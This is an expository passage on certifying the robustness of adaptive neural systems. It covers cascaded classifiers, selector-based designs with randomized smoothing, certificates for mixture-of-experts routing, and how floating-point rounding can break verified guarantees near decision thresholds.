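Proving that each part of an adaptive system is robust does not prove that the whole system is. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied systems that try several classifiers in order and use the first one that can certify its own answer. Suppose the first classifier cannot certify its answer for an image, and the second certifies "cat". For a slightly changed image, the first classifier may certify "dog". The system's answer then changes from "cat" to "dog", even though both certificates can be valid for their own classifiers.

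Mangal and colleagues found such counterexamples for up to 88% of the images that a system had supposedly classified correctly and robustly. One system's claimed certified accuracy was 97%, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. They proposed weighted voting among all the classifiers instead, which allows a valid proof for the whole system.

Another solution is to certify the choice as well. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a certified network with a more accurate one that has no guarantee, and a selector chooses between them for each image. An image is certified only if no perturbation within the budget can change the selector's choice or the certified network's label. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the system reached 90.1% accuracy on clean images and 27.5% certified accuracy.

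Horváth and colleagues extended this design to ImageNet with randomized smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The vote cannot change if the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p a lower bound on the winner's share of votes, q an upper bound on any other class's share, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is 0.64. If the selector's own radius is only 0.40, the certificate for the whole system covers 0.40.

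The system scored 80.0% on clean ImageNet images, with 28.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. These certificates hold with high statistical confidence but are not certain. Computing them takes many runs of the selector and the certified network for each image, so the design improves accuracy but doesn't save computation.

### Certificates for expert routing

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models. It masks random words in a text and records which experts the model uses most. It then tries to certify that these experts stay within a larger pool, and that a model restricted to the pool keeps its label. When the experts had to stay exactly the same, the method certified none of the tested texts.

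The largest model, Phi-3.5-MoE, has 42 billion parameters. On film reviews, an existing smoothing method certified 94% of texts, but attacks broke 36% of those certificates. CertMoE certified 38% of texts, and the attacks broke none of its certificates. In other tests, up to 17% of CertMoE's certificates failed, although it allows only a 10% chance of failure.

Wang and colleagues blame changes in routing for the older methods' failures, but this is doubtful because randomized smoothing works for any function, including one with hard gates. A more basic problem is that the tests masked only 20% of the words, so a changed word remains visible in about 80% of the copies. If the model reacts to it every time, the majority vote can change. Both the older methods and CertMoE rule this out with a constant estimated from samples, but that constant may be too low for an unseen perturbed text. CertMoE's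 results therefore support the claim that it is a stricter filter more than the claim that it proves the outcome cannot change.

### Rounding errors near a threshold

Even a correct proof may not hold for the software that runs the network. Many verifiers model networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they calculate. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results for a trained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose output depends on the order and precision of a computer's calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

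When a network chooses its path by comparing a value with a hard threshold, a tiny rounding error can change the path. Suppose an exit requires a confidence of 0.90. If a verifier proves that the confidence stays above 0.92, an error of 0.000001 makes no difference, but if the proven lower bound is 0.9000001, the same error could prevent the exit. A proof for a deployed adaptive network therefore needs bounds that clear each threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error.
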